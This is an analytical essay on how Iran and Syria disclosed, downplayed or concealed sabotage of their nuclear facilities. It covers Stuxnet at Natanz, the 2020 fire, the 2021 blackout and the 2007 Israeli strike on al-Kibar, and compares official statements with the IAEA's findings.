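The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected Natanz and reported on it every quarter. On 2 November 2009, Iran was feeding uranium into 3,936 centrifuges and had installed another 4,756, according to the IAEA (2009). By the end of January 2010, it had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26 and was emptying two cascades in another module. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) reported these changes in February but gave no cause.

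International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cameras filmed workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* cites diplomats who said Iran removed 900 to 1,000 centrifuges. Iranian officials told the IAEA that the centrifuges had been idle for several months and needed refurbishing. Inspectors examined them but could not tell why they had failed.

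In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found Stuxnet on computers in Iran. Outsiders were not certain of its target. In September, Arms Control Wonk's *The Mystery of Stuxnet* (2010) still suggested that it might be Bushehr, a nuclear power station Russia was helping to complete. That month Iranian officials admitted an infection at Bushehr. The plant's head said the worm had affected only staff's personal computers, and the telecommunications minister said it had not seriously damaged government systems. The Independent reported that the authorities blamed "foreign enemies" for creating it.

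Ali Akbar Salehi, the vice-president in charge of the nuclear program, denied that the worm had delayed the start-up of Bushehr (Common Dreams, 2010). On 5 October a foreign ministry spokesman called the worm part of a covert Western plot (Dareini, 2010, *Iran claims computer worm is Western plot*). Officials did not say whether the worm had reached Natanz.

In November 2010 Symantec found that Stuxnet attacked only equipment using frequency converters from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish, running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, which pointed to centrifuges. On 16 November no cascade at Natanz was enriching uranium. Six days later Iran told the IAEA that 28 cascades were working again. The agency's report of 23 November, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), mentions the halt in a footnote without explaining it.

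Diplomats disclosed the shutdown to the Associated Press the day before that report came out. IAEA figures already showed that the number of operating centrifuges had fallen from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in September 2010. On 23 November Salehi said that Westerners had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", but that Iranian experts had stopped it before it did any harm. He did not say which sites, according to Governance Now's *Computer worm didn't harm nuclear program*.

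On 29 November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told a news conference that Iran's enemies had "succeeded in creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges". He said they had used software installed in electronic parts, and that Iranian experts had since solved the problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus* called this the first Iranian admission that malware had affected centrifuges. When a reporter asked whether the software was Stuxnet, Ahmadinejad replied that his answer was "silence" (Erdbrink 2010, *Ahmadinejad*).

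Earlier that day, attackers on motorcycles had attached bombs to the cars of two Iranian nuclear scientists, killing Majid Shahriari and wounding Fereydoun Abbasi.

In mid-January 2011 the New York Times reported that American and Israeli intelligence had developed Stuxnet. Saeed Jalili, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, blamed the United States in a television interview broadcast on 17 January. Three days later Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, contradicted his president by saying in Moscow that the viruses "could not do anything to the Iranian centrifuges" (AFP, *Cyber-attack did not affect Iran nuclear programme*, 2011). According to RFE/RL, the head of Iran's civil-defence organisation later said that investigations had traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

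### Coding the statements

The table applies Baram's four strategies to these statements and adds what each one said about damage.

| Date | What Iran said | What inspectors had found | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | Idle machines needed refurbishing | 900–1,000 centrifuges removed, cause unknown | None, if Iran did not yet know of an attack |
| September 2010 | Foreign enemies' worm infected staff computers at Bushehr | 3,772 centrifuges operating, down from 4,920 in May 2009 | Disclosure without attribution at Bushehr; silence about Natanz |
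| 5 October 2010 | The worm was a Western plot | No new finding | Public attribution, but to no particular state |
| 23 November 2010 | Westerners attacked nuclear sites and did no harm | Natanz had stopped enriching for up to a week | Public attribution, but to no particular state; damage denied |
| 29 November 2010 | Enemies caused problems in a few centrifuges | No new finding | Public attribution; damage downplayed |
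| 17 January 2011 | The United States was responsible | No new finding | Public attribution |
| 20 January 2011 | Viruses did nothing to the centrifuges | No new finding | No attacker named; damage denied |

Some of these codes are debatable. "The West" is not a state, so a stricter coder might count the statements of 5 October and 23 November as disclosure without attribution. Ahmadinejad called the attackers only "they" in the remarks usually quoted from 29 November, but Zetter (2010) reports in *Iran* that he blamed Israel and the West.

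Under the looser coding, Iran had adopted the most open of the four strategies nearly eight weeks before it admitted any damage to its centrifuges. Iran was fairly willing to say who had attacked it, but much more secretive about where the worm had struck and what it had broken. No one has shown the September statements to be false, but they drew attention to a power station where little had happened and away from the plant where centrifuges had broken.

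### When Iran knew

Salehi's account implies that Iran discovered the virus in about mid-2009 and hid it for more than a year, which is unlikely. Iran removed centrifuges en masse months after he said his experts had stopped the attack. Warrick reports that analysts concluded Stuxnet struck Natanz twice, in late 2009 and in the spring of 2010. According to a February 2011 analysis quoted in the Iran Times, the Iranians were "unlikely to know" what was breaking their machines.

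Iran had some reason to suspect sabotage. Albright and colleagues cite a report that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with frequency converters bought in Turkey for the pilot plant at Natanz. But such tampering would have led engineers to distrust the parts they bought, and changing suppliers would not have removed Stuxnet from the controllers. Ahmadinejad's phrase about software installed in electronic parts fits tampered components at least as well as a worm.

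Iran was probably not trying to conceal sabotage when it told inspectors in early 2010 that it was refurbishing centrifuges. It had an embarrassing number of broken machines, and it might have given the same bland explanation after an ordinary manufacturing fault. The explanation may have been partly true, since 12 of the 18 cascades in module A26 were under vacuum but not enriching in November 2009.

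How much Iran knew between June and mid-November 2010 is harder to judge. Its engineers could read what the security companies published about the worm and, unlike the IAEA, they knew which controllers and converters Natanz used. This put them in a better position than anyone outside to work out that Natanz was the target, but no public evidence shows when they did so. Iran's silence about Natanz in September could have been concealment, or officials may still have been checking.

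By 23 November Salehi knew that the virus had reached nuclear sites. Six days later the president said experts had found the cause of the centrifuge problems and fixed it. Unless they did both in less than a week, Salehi's claim that no harm had been done was false when he made it, although he may not have been told. The public record therefore best supports a narrow concealment, which concerned the damage and began about five months after the worm's discovery.

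### How much damage there was to hide

Ahmadinejad's "limited number" was a fair description if he meant the centrifuges that Iran had removed, which were about 1,000, or roughly one in nine, of the 8,692 installed in November 2009. At the normal failure rate, a plant of that size would have lost about 430 in six months anyway. But USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* puts the total number of centrifuges broken since 2007 at about 2,000, so this episode accounted for around half of them.

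Enriched uranium production held up better than the centrifuges did. By IAEA figures and Iran's estimates, Natanz made 1,375 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas between 22 November 2009 and 31 October 2010, or about 120 kilograms a month. According to *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010), the monthly average rose from 116 to 133 kilograms in the last three months of that period. More centrifuges were running by the end, and output per machine seems to have fallen by about 10 per cent, though the figures are too coarse to be sure. Iran also needed more uranium feed to make the same amount of product.

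In February 2011 the same institute estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The institute concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

The loss of centrifuges may have mattered more in the long run, because the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. Iran had already used about 11,000, including those that broke, which left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more. Module A26 had still not recovered by August 2010. But by the Cato Institute's figures, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, so any shortage did not stop the program. These totals don't measure how much Iran would have produced without the attack.

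Stuxnet may not have broken all, or even most, of the centrifuges that failed at Natanz. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the converters the worm targeted. Module A26 was already having problems in the summer of 2009, and poorly made parts could explain some of the failures, although the neighbouring module ran fairly well. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. Ahmadinejad's admission is some of the best evidence that malware did damage centrifuges, since he had little reason to invent it.

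### Why Iran admitted some damage and denied the rest

Iranian officials usually commented on Stuxnet after others had made information public. Their September statements followed the security companies' discovery of the worm, Salehi's came a day after diplomats disclosed the shutdown, and Jalili's came after the New York Times report. This fits Baram's view that a target gives up full concealment when it can no longer maintain it.

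Security companies and inspectors both contributed to this pressure. The companies had shown that Stuxnet could wreck centrifuges, but only the inspectors' findings that centrifuges were breaking and the plant had stopped indicated that it had worked. The inspectors would have had no explanation for the damage if Stuxnet had stayed inside Natanz. Its designers had to let it spread to improve its chances of reaching a removable drive that someone would carry into the plant, which also made discovery more likely.

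Exposure forced Iran to say something in November, but Ahmadinejad did not have to admit sabotage. The IAEA had given no cause for the halt, so he could have blamed maintenance or repeated Salehi's denial. The bombings that morning may have influenced him. At the same news conference he accused Israel and Western governments of involvement in the killing, and an admission of minor sabotage fitted that accusation. It would have been harder to present Iran as untouched by its enemies on a day when they had apparently killed one of its leading scientists. However, he may have decided before the bombs went off to admit the damage.

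Carson's theory of escalation explains little of Iran's response, because a government that feared public demands for revenge would not have begun accusing the West in October. Still, denying the damage might have helped to limit those demands by giving hawks less to avenge, and accusing "Westerners" did not commit Iran to punishing any particular country.

Protecting the program's reputation better explains Iran's response. Salehi praised the young scientists who had stopped the virus, and Soltanieh said that neither sanctions nor viruses could stop Iran from enriching uranium. One diplomat told Warrick that the plant's managers "were determined that the IAEA's reports would not show any drop in production". In November, Iran was also less than three weeks from planned talks with six world powers, and admitting serious damage could have weakened its position.

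Iran's behavior is also consistent with wanting mainly to deny the attackers a damage assessment. The attackers could learn from the IAEA how many centrifuges Iran had removed, but not whether their code had broken them. Ahmadinejad withheld that information by refusing to name Stuxnet. A fuller account might also have revealed how Iran obtained its control equipment. Siemens had stopped selling Iran the controllers years earlier, so any later purchases would have been illicit, and Iran had never let inspectors examine the plant's controls closely.

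The available evidence does not show whether Iran downplayed the damage to protect its reputation or to keep the attackers from assessing it. The denial of January 2011 slightly favours reputation, because Iran had by then replaced many of the broken machines and a damage assessment would have been less useful to the attackers. But Soltanieh was speaking in Moscow, largely about the Bushehr reactor, and promised that there would be no "second Chernobyl". Two months earlier, an unnamed official had told the Associated Press that Stuxnet could cause a meltdown there. Soltanieh may have been trying to calm people worried about the reactor, and have given little thought to anyone estimating centrifuge losses at Natanz.

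## Iran's changing accounts of the 2020 fire and 2021 blackout at Natanz

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked the building at Natanz where Iran assembled its advanced centrifuges. Iran took 52 days to call it sabotage. When the plant lost power on 11 April 2021, officials called it an accident in the morning and terrorism by the evening. Israel was the suspected attacker in both cases, and the same spokesman broke the news, so comparing them can help to show what leads a state to acknowledge sabotage.

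### Seven weeks in 2020

Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, gave the first account of the fire. He reported an incident at a shed under construction and said it had hurt nobody and had not slowed enrichment, according to Press TV's *Cause of incident at Natanz nuclear site identified* (2020). Later that day an unnamed security official told the state-run channel that there was no evidence of sabotage. The state news agency IRNA took a harder line in an editorial quoted in AFP's *Iran says identifies cause of nuclear 'accident'* (2020), warning that Iran would have to rethink its strategy if there were signs that Israel or the United States had crossed its "red lines".

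On 3 July a spokesman for the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, said that investigators had found the main cause of the fire but that the council would announce it "at a proper time" because of "security considerations". The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hints a cyber attack caused fire at nuclear facility* (2020) reports that three Iranian officials told Reuters anonymously the same day that they believed a cyberattack had caused the fire, though they offered no evidence. The head of civil defence, Gholamreza Jalali, told state television that Iran would respond if it could prove a cyberattack, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

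The three anonymous officials were probably mistaken in suspecting a cyberattack. In late July Mojtaba Zolnour, who chaired parliament's national security committee, ruled out a drone, missile, rocket or bomb but spoke of traces of an explosion from inside, according to The National's *Iran’s nuclear agency says 'sabotage' caused Natanz nuclear site blast* (2020). The Revolutionary Guards also reportedly ruled out a cyberattack, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace. The officials may have been guessing, with Stuxnet in mind.

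On 5 July Kamalvandi admitted "significant damage" and said the fire could slow the development of advanced centrifuges in the medium term. By then outsiders could see the damage. The nuclear organisation had released a photograph of the burnt building, and satellite images taken on 4 and 5 July showed that the main assembly hall was probably beyond repair.

Kamalvandi confirmed on 23 August that the cause was sabotage. According to AFP's *Iran says 'sabotage' caused Natanz nuclear site blast* (2020), he said security officials would explain "in due course" how the explosion had happened and with what materials. Two weeks later he said that security officials had identified the culprits and knew their motives and methods, but he would not name them, according to IRNA's *AEOI Spokesman* (2020).

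For most of July and August, Iran admitted the damage but refused to give a cause. None of Baram's four strategies quite describes this. Withholding a cause was also unusual for Iran that summer. The Iran Primer lists 19 other fires, explosions and accidents, and the government attributed nearly all of them to causes such as gas leaks and mechanical failures. Many of these explanations may have been true. But officials blamed the June explosion on a gas leak at the Parchin military base, and state television showed charred tanks, while satellite images indicated that the blast happened at the Khojir missile plant.

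The government could have told a similar story about Natanz. The discrepancy at Khojir may have made officials more careful, especially about a site that international inspectors visited regularly. Withholding the cause also let them announce sabotage later without contradicting themselves.

Hours before Iranian state media reported the 2020 explosion at Natanz, BBC Persian received a claim of responsibility from the "Cheetahs of the Homeland", who said that they were dissidents inside Iran's security establishment. BBC Persian warned that foreign agents might have written it. DFRLab's *What the Natanz explosion signaled to Iran’s disinformation apparatus* (2020) treats the group as fictitious and compares it to the front groups that Iran invents to hide its role in operations. The claim made it harder to believe that the explosion was an accident. Iran could have blamed the group instead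 of Israel, but that would have meant admitting that people in its own security services had turned against it.

It is hard to tell how much Iran knew. The council said on 3 July that it had found the cause, but four weeks later Zolnour said investigations were continuing. Investigators may have quickly established that there had been an explosion but needed longer to learn who had planted what. Or the council may have exaggerated its progress to look in control.

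The "security considerations" are a little easier to judge. By September Iran said it knew how the saboteurs had worked, and by April 2021 it had opened a replacement factory, but it had still not published its findings. Protecting a source or avoiding embarrassment could explain this. Members of parliament who visited the site concluded that there had been a "security breach", and a government spokesman, Ali Rabiei, called the involvement of insiders "one of the strong theories", according to Iran International's *Iran Spokesman Says 'Internal Elements' Suspected In Natanz Explosion*. A full account would have revealed to Iranians how someone got explosives into one of the most closely guarded buildings in the country.

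MEES, an energy newsletter, saw a political motive in the piecemeal release of information. Iran was under pressure from Britain, France and Germany over inspections and had just agreed to let inspectors visit two disputed sites. Reminding others that it was itself a victim may have helped Iran that month.

### One day in 2021

On Saturday 10 April 2021, President Hassan Rouhani opened the replacement factory and, in a ceremony shown on state television, ordered technicians to feed uranium gas into 164 new IR-6 centrifuges. Natanz lost power early the next morning. Kamalvandi reported an accident in the enrichment plant's electrical circuit. *'Suspicious' blackout strikes Iran's Natanz nuclear site* (Gambrell and Ben Zion, 2021) reports that he said there was no damage and nobody yet knew the cause, and that he declined to comment when an interviewer asked whether it was a technical defect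 or sabotage.

Kamalvandi may not have meant to call the blackout an accident. Israel Hayom's *Iran calls blackout at Natanz site 'nuclear terrorism'* (2021) points out that the Farsi word state television attributed to him can mean either "incident" or "accident". English versions of the 2020 statements differ in the same way. The Security Council's spokesman discusses the cause of an "accident" in AFP's version and of an "incident" in Press TV's. A researcher who codes such statements from translations could record partial concealment when a government had not committed to any cause.

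By that evening Ali Akbar Salehi, who again headed the nuclear program, had called the blackout "nuclear terrorism". He blamed opponents of Iran's industrial and political progress but named no country, according to AFP's *Iran atomic agency says nuclear facility hit by act of 'terrorism'* (2021). Israel Hayom first posted its story at 08:14 and last updated it, with Salehi's statement, at 18:30, so the change took roughly ten hours.

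On Monday the foreign ministry's spokesman and the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, both blamed Israel and promised revenge. But in a letter to the UN Secretary-General that day, reproduced in The Iran Primer (2021), Zarif wrote that Iran was "refraining from any final judgement as to the culprit" until it had finished investigating. Iran thus publicly attributed the attack in the media but, at least formally, disclosed it without attribution at the United Nations. The letter listed Israel's past attacks and threats, which left little doubt about whom Zarif suspected. By not formally accusing Israel, Iran may have avoided having to produce evidence.

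On Tuesday Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent and install 1,000 more centrifuges. Rouhani told his cabinet on Wednesday that this was "the answer to your malice", according to Press TV's *Rouhani* (2021). On Saturday 17 April state television named Reza Karimi, 43, as a suspect and said he had fled the country before the explosion. RFE/RL's *Iran Names Suspect In Natanz Centrifuge Attack* notes that the broadcast did not explain how he might have got into the plant. Iran had by then blamed a state as well as naming a suspect, but it had still said little about how the attack worked.

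### What Iran said about the damage in 2021

Iran's account of the damage also changed quickly. On Sunday Kamalvandi said there was no damage. On Monday the foreign ministry admitted that the attack had damaged IR-1 centrifuges, the oldest type in use, while Salehi insisted that enrichment had not stopped. Kamalvandi then confirmed that there had been an explosion but called the harm minor. He spoke from a hospital bed after falling about 20 feet down a hole while visiting the site. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* quotes Olli Heinonen, a former senior international inspector, who took the fall as a sign of serious damage because nuclear plants do not normally have open holes that deep.

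The first denial could have been an honest mistake, but engineers had good reason to expect broken centrifuges. The attack had knocked out both the main and emergency power supplies. When a centrifuge suddenly loses power, it passes through speeds at which it vibrates, and the rotor can scrape against its casing and break apart. Technicians cannot see this damage until they remove the casing, but David Albright, the head of the institute that analysed Stuxnet's effects, told Zetter that people would hear the machines breaking throughout the plant.

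Some Iranian politicians gave much worse accounts. Alireza Zakani, who ran parliament's research centre, said the attack had destroyed "thousands of centrifuges". He claimed that saboteurs had hidden 300 pounds of explosives in equipment Iran had sent abroad for repair, according to The Iran Primer. Fereydoun Abbasi, the scientist who had survived the bombing of November 2010 and now chaired parliament's energy committee, described the plan to cut both power supplies as "very beautiful". Members of parliament could embarrass the government by stressing the losses, so their figures are no more neutral than Salehi's.

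The attackers' estimates were not neutral either. Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman (2021) report in *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage* that American and Israeli intelligence officials said Iran would need at least nine months to restore production. Heinonen thought Iran could do it in about six if it had the parts, by leaving the wrecked centrifuges in place and installing better ones elsewhere in the hall. He estimated that an IR-2m was four times as powerful as an IR-1, so 1,500 IR-2ms would replace all of Natanz's roughly 6,000 IR-1s.

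ASIS International's *Disruption at Iranian Atomic Site Called ‘Nuclear Terrorism’* (2021) cites the New York Times as observing that Iran tends to report no damage at first after sabotage, then revise its account. Iran did this in both Natanz cases, revising its account three days after the 2020 fire and one day after the 2021 blackout.

### Why the second admission came faster

The two attacks differed in several ways that might explain why Iran waited weeks to mention sabotage in 2020 and only hours in 2021.

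| | July 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of damage | Burnt building above ground, in satellite images within days | Broken machines underground, hidden from satellites |
| Attacker's publicity | Claim by an unknown group; anonymous sources named Israel | Israeli media reported an Israeli attack the same day |
| Diplomacy | No talks with Washington; dispute over a UN arms embargo | Talks in Vienna had begun five days earlier |
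| Iran's announced reply | Conditional threats and a promise to rebuild | 60 per cent enrichment and better centrifuges |
| Time until Iran alleged sabotage | 52 days | About ten hours |

Iran spoke sooner about the 2021 attack, whose damage outsiders could not see, so the visibility of the damage cannot explain the difference between its two responses. Satellite images may have forced Iran to admit how bad the 2020 fire was, but they did not force it to disclose the cause.

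Investigators probably found the cause easier to identify in 2021, because a plant's main and emergency power rarely fail together by chance, while a workshop fire can start in many ways. The blackout was also the second attack on the site in nine months, so officials would have suspected sabotage at once. A spokesman for parliament's energy committee was already calling it "very suspicious" on Twitter while Kamalvandi still claimed not to know the cause.

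Israeli press reports added to the pressure on Iran. On Sunday, several outlets reported that Israel had carried out a cyberattack, and the public broadcaster Kan attributed it to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Kan's sources also said the damage was worse than Iran had admitted, according to Hafezi's report for Reuters. Late that night, after Salehi had spoken, Israeli outlets published identical remarks from "intelligence sources", who credited Mossad and said the attack had set Iran back by about nine months. The Media Line's *Escalation with Iran ‘Cynically Exploited by Netanyahu,’ Critics Warn* (2021) presents Zarif's accusation on Monday as a response to these remarks. The earlier reports may therefore have hastened Iran's admission of sabotage, and the later ones may have led it to name Israel sooner.

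But leaks cannot be the whole explanation. In July 2020 the New York Times and the Washington Post also reported that Israel had planted a bomb, citing a Middle Eastern intelligence source, and Iran still waited until late August to call the fire sabotage. Israel was more guarded in 2020 than in 2021. After the fire, its defence minister, Benny Gantz, said only that Israel was not "necessarily" behind every incident in Iran. On the day of the 2021 attack, the Israeli military's chief of staff hinted in public that his forces were involved.

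The talks in Vienna gave Iran a reason to say publicly that the 2021 blackout was sabotage. Negotiators were trying to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's program in exchange for sanctions relief and which President Trump had abandoned in 2018. An unexplained power cut the morning after a televised ceremony would have made Iran look incompetent. Calling it sabotage supported Iran's argument that Israel was trying to wreck diplomacy, and Zarif cited it in a letter demanding that Washington lift its sanctions.

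Nothing comparable was available to Iran in July 2020. Iran was refusing to negotiate under sanctions, and the United States was trying to extend a UN arms embargo due to expire in October.

### Having an answer ready

In April 2021, Zarif and Rouhani could also tell Iranians how the government would respond to the attack. A response that the government can announce at once meets the public's demand for action and lowers c, the penalty for a futile accusation in the blame game, even if the response does the attacker little harm.

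Enrichment to 60 per cent suited this purpose well. *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021), published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, explains that Iran had no realistic use for the material and could not make a useful nuclear explosive from it. But enriching it further to 90 per cent, which is weapons-grade, would take only a short step. Iran enriched the uranium in an above-ground pilot plant that the attack does not seem to have damaged. It announced on 16 April that it was producing 9 grams an hour, or about a kilogram every five days, and soon reduced the rate. SIPRI concludes that Iran cared more about showing that it could make the material than about making it. Iran could also stop at any time, so the step didn't prevent a return to the nuclear deal.

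The response let Rouhani sound vengeful while continuing to negotiate. The deputy chairman of parliament's security committee wanted to halt the talks because "talks under pressure have no meaning". Rouhani replied that Iran would now join the talks "with fuller hands", and Zarif said Iran would not fall into Israel's trap by letting the sabotage affect the talks.

Iran announced the new enrichment level two days after Salehi's statement, and said then that it had only just begun to modify its equipment. Both facts count against the idea that Iran admitted the attack because it had a response, since Salehi may not have known on Sunday what the response would be. But he promised that day to keep improving Iran's nuclear technology to thwart the attackers, so the general idea of the response already existed.

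The other difficulty is that Iran could also have raised its enrichment in July 2020, when it was enriching to only about 4.5 per cent. Doing so might have helped Washington argue for the arms embargo and angered the European governments whose support Iran needed. Iran had no response that would improve its position until the Vienna talks, when it could use every advance in enrichment as a bargaining chip. Diplomacy and the availability of a useful response were therefore closely linked, and two cases cannot show which mattered more.

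The nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in November 2020, between the two attacks. Zarif pointed to an Israeli role, and in December Iran decided to enrich uranium to just under 20 per cent. This resembles the pattern of 2021, but Iran would have struggled to disguise a shooting on a public road, whatever response it had available.

### Whether silence in 2020 prevented retaliation

Iran's threats in July 2020 all depended on a finding that it had not yet announced. On 13 July, the foreign ministry said Iran would retaliate if it concluded that a "regime" or "government" was responsible (Kerstein, 2020, *Iran Threatens Retaliation if It Concludes a ‘Regime’ or ‘Government’ Behind Natanz*). Withholding the cause probably let the government delay a response, since nobody could accuse it of breaking its word while the investigation had no public result.

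Silence is less likely to have prevented a reprisal altogether. If silence had been the main restraint, pressure to retaliate should have grown after 23 August, when Iran confirmed the sabotage, but Iran announced no reprisal then either. However, Iran still named no state, which may have been enough to limit demands for revenge.

The American election of November 2020 offers another explanation for Iran's restraint. The Washington Institute argued that Iranian leaders almost certainly did not want Trump to win a second term, and that a dramatic attack before the vote might help him. The Times of Israel's *Iran said refraining from attack on US* (2020) describes a report that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had forbidden serious military action against the United States but allowed extensive hacking. These accounts concern American targets, but a war with Israel could also have helped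 Trump. Iran would therefore have had reason to wait before retaliating, whatever it said about Natanz.

Iran may have retaliated in secret. Zetter mentions cyberattacks on Israel's water supply after the July fire. But Israel had already confirmed an attempted breach of its water controls in April, so the later attacks could have been part of an existing campaign. If they were a reprisal, Iran's reticence about Natanz limited the public dispute while covert attacks continued, much as Carson would expect.

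Some Israelis believed that publicity made retaliation more likely. Military officials told Haaretz in April 2021 that heavy press coverage could push Iran into a strike that it might not otherwise make, according to The New Arab's *Israel's 'dangerous' anti-Iran leaks war 'will blow up', military officials* (2021). Gantz asked for an investigation into the leaks and hinted that they had led Tehran to seek revenge, according to Ynet's *Gantz asks Shin Bet to open an investigation into security leaks*. He also had political reasons to complain, because he was a rival of the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom critics accused of using the attack to help himself form a government.

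### Downplaying after open strikes

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites and announced the attacks, so Iran could no longer hide the cause. Its officials disagreed in public about the damage. On 25 June a foreign ministry spokesman told Al Jazeera that the nuclear installations were "badly damaged". The next day Khamenei said that the American strikes had achieved nothing significant and that Trump had exaggerated them, while the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the damage serious. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which made it harder for outsiders to find out who was right.

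Iran remained less frank about incidents for which nobody claimed responsibility. Officials publicly blamed gas leaks for many of the fires and explosions that followed the war that summer. Three Iranian officials privately told the New York Times that they believed many were sabotage. As in July 2020, the anonymous officials may have had inside knowledge or may only have been guessing.

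## Syria's silence after the 2007 strike on its reactor

Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly complete nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Syria had not declared the reactor, so it could not complain fully about the attack without revealing what Israel had destroyed. Iran did not face this problem at Natanz, because it had declared its enrichment plant there and international inspectors visited regularly.

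### What Syria said

Syria was the first to report the raid. That morning a military spokesman said that Israeli aircraft had broken the sound barrier and dropped ammunition "in deserted areas" before air defences drove them off, according to Crail's *NK-Syria Nuclear Connection Questionable*. He said they had caused no casualties or damage. Syria complained formally to the United Nations about the intrusion, but its ambassador there said on 15 September that "there was no target".

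President Bashar al-Assad changed this account on 1 October, when he told the BBC that Israel had hit an "unused military building". He would not say why Israel would bomb something of no value. Ten days later he told a Tunisian newspaper that the building was an unfinished military installation and that nobody had been in it. The journalist David Makovsky later reported that the bombs had killed ten to three dozen workers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike*.

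Syria's response fits Baram's four strategies poorly. Within hours, Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, but it concealed the attack by denying that there had been a target. Syria could have said nothing, but *An Israeli Watershed* (Zisser, 2008) suggests that Assad may have wanted to speak before Israel did, because Israel had announced earlier operations itself.

Some of the officials who issued the denials, including the spokesman and the ambassador, may have believed them, though Assad knew they were false. He had given the project to an aide, Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, who ran it outside the defence establishment and sent sensitive messages on paper by motorcycle courier. According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), even senior military officials did not know about the project.

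### What inspectors found

Within seven weeks of the strike, Syria removed much of the equipment, demolished what was left of the building and buried it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) also describes how Syria changed the site's water pipes. The pipes had carried river water to the building and back, as a reactor's cooling system would. Syria told inspectors that the pumps supplied a water treatment works about five kilometres away, but before the raid they were not connected to it. Afterwards, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a new one to the treatment works, which made the site match Syria's explanation.

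IAEA inspectors visited al-Kibar on 23 June 2008. They could enter all the buildings still standing but received no documents about the destroyed one, which Syria now said had been related to missiles. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israel's missiles, but the IAEA thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution. Syria then refused further visits, arguing that it had no further obligations to the agency over a military site. The IAEA replied that its agreement with Syria made no exception for military sites.

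In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its size and layout resembled those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and the pumps could have cooled a reactor with the same heat output, 25 megawatts. The following month the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

More evidence emerged after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a site that Syria had never declared. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the nuclear material there. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. Syria had made the reactor's fuel at its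 own plant, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). At al-Kibar, excavators uncovered a buried cooling structure.

The agency also linked another site to planned reprocessing, the step that separates plutonium from used fuel. Grossi said the reactor was of a type well suited to making material for weapons but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", according to Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). On 9 September 2026 the board declared that Syria was no longer in breach.

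### Why Israel kept quiet

Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until March 2018. Its officials then said they had kept quiet to let Assad save face and to avoid escalation after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, according to JNS's *Israel officially confirms its 2007 airstrike destroying Syrian nuclear reactor*.

There was reason to worry about escalation in 2007. Assad had treated the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah as a victory for Hezbollah and threatened a similar campaign to recover the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. Syria had Scud missiles that could reach all of Israel. The Israeli and Syrian armies were training and fortifying their positions, and analysts feared that a small incident could start a war.

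Participants in the discussions confirm that this reasoning came before the raid. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time of the raid, said in August 2026 that leaders had asked how Assad would respond if Israel destroyed the reactor. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser in the White House, wrote that the Israelis thought public statements might force Assad to answer the humiliation with an attack. Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing* (2018) quotes him as writing that "if, however, we all shut up, he might do nothing". President George W. Bush had wanted to expose the reactor and press Syria through diplomacy. Once Israel decided to strike, he told his staff to drop that plan and maintain "absolute silence", according to Daily Alert's summary of Abrams's article.

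Michael Hayden, who then ran the CIA, recalled in Ynetnews that his analysts expected all-out war if the United States bombed the reactor. He said they were wrong and Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, was right. But the analysts were predicting Assad's response to an American attack, so their error does not show that Israel's silence kept him from retaliating.

These accounts are good evidence of what Israeli and American leaders believed, but none comes from anyone who knew why Assad held back. Israel's silence also spared Arab governments from having to take a position, a diplomatic benefit that Israeli officials did not mention in 2018. North Korea condemned the raid, but Zisser notes that every Arab government ignored it.

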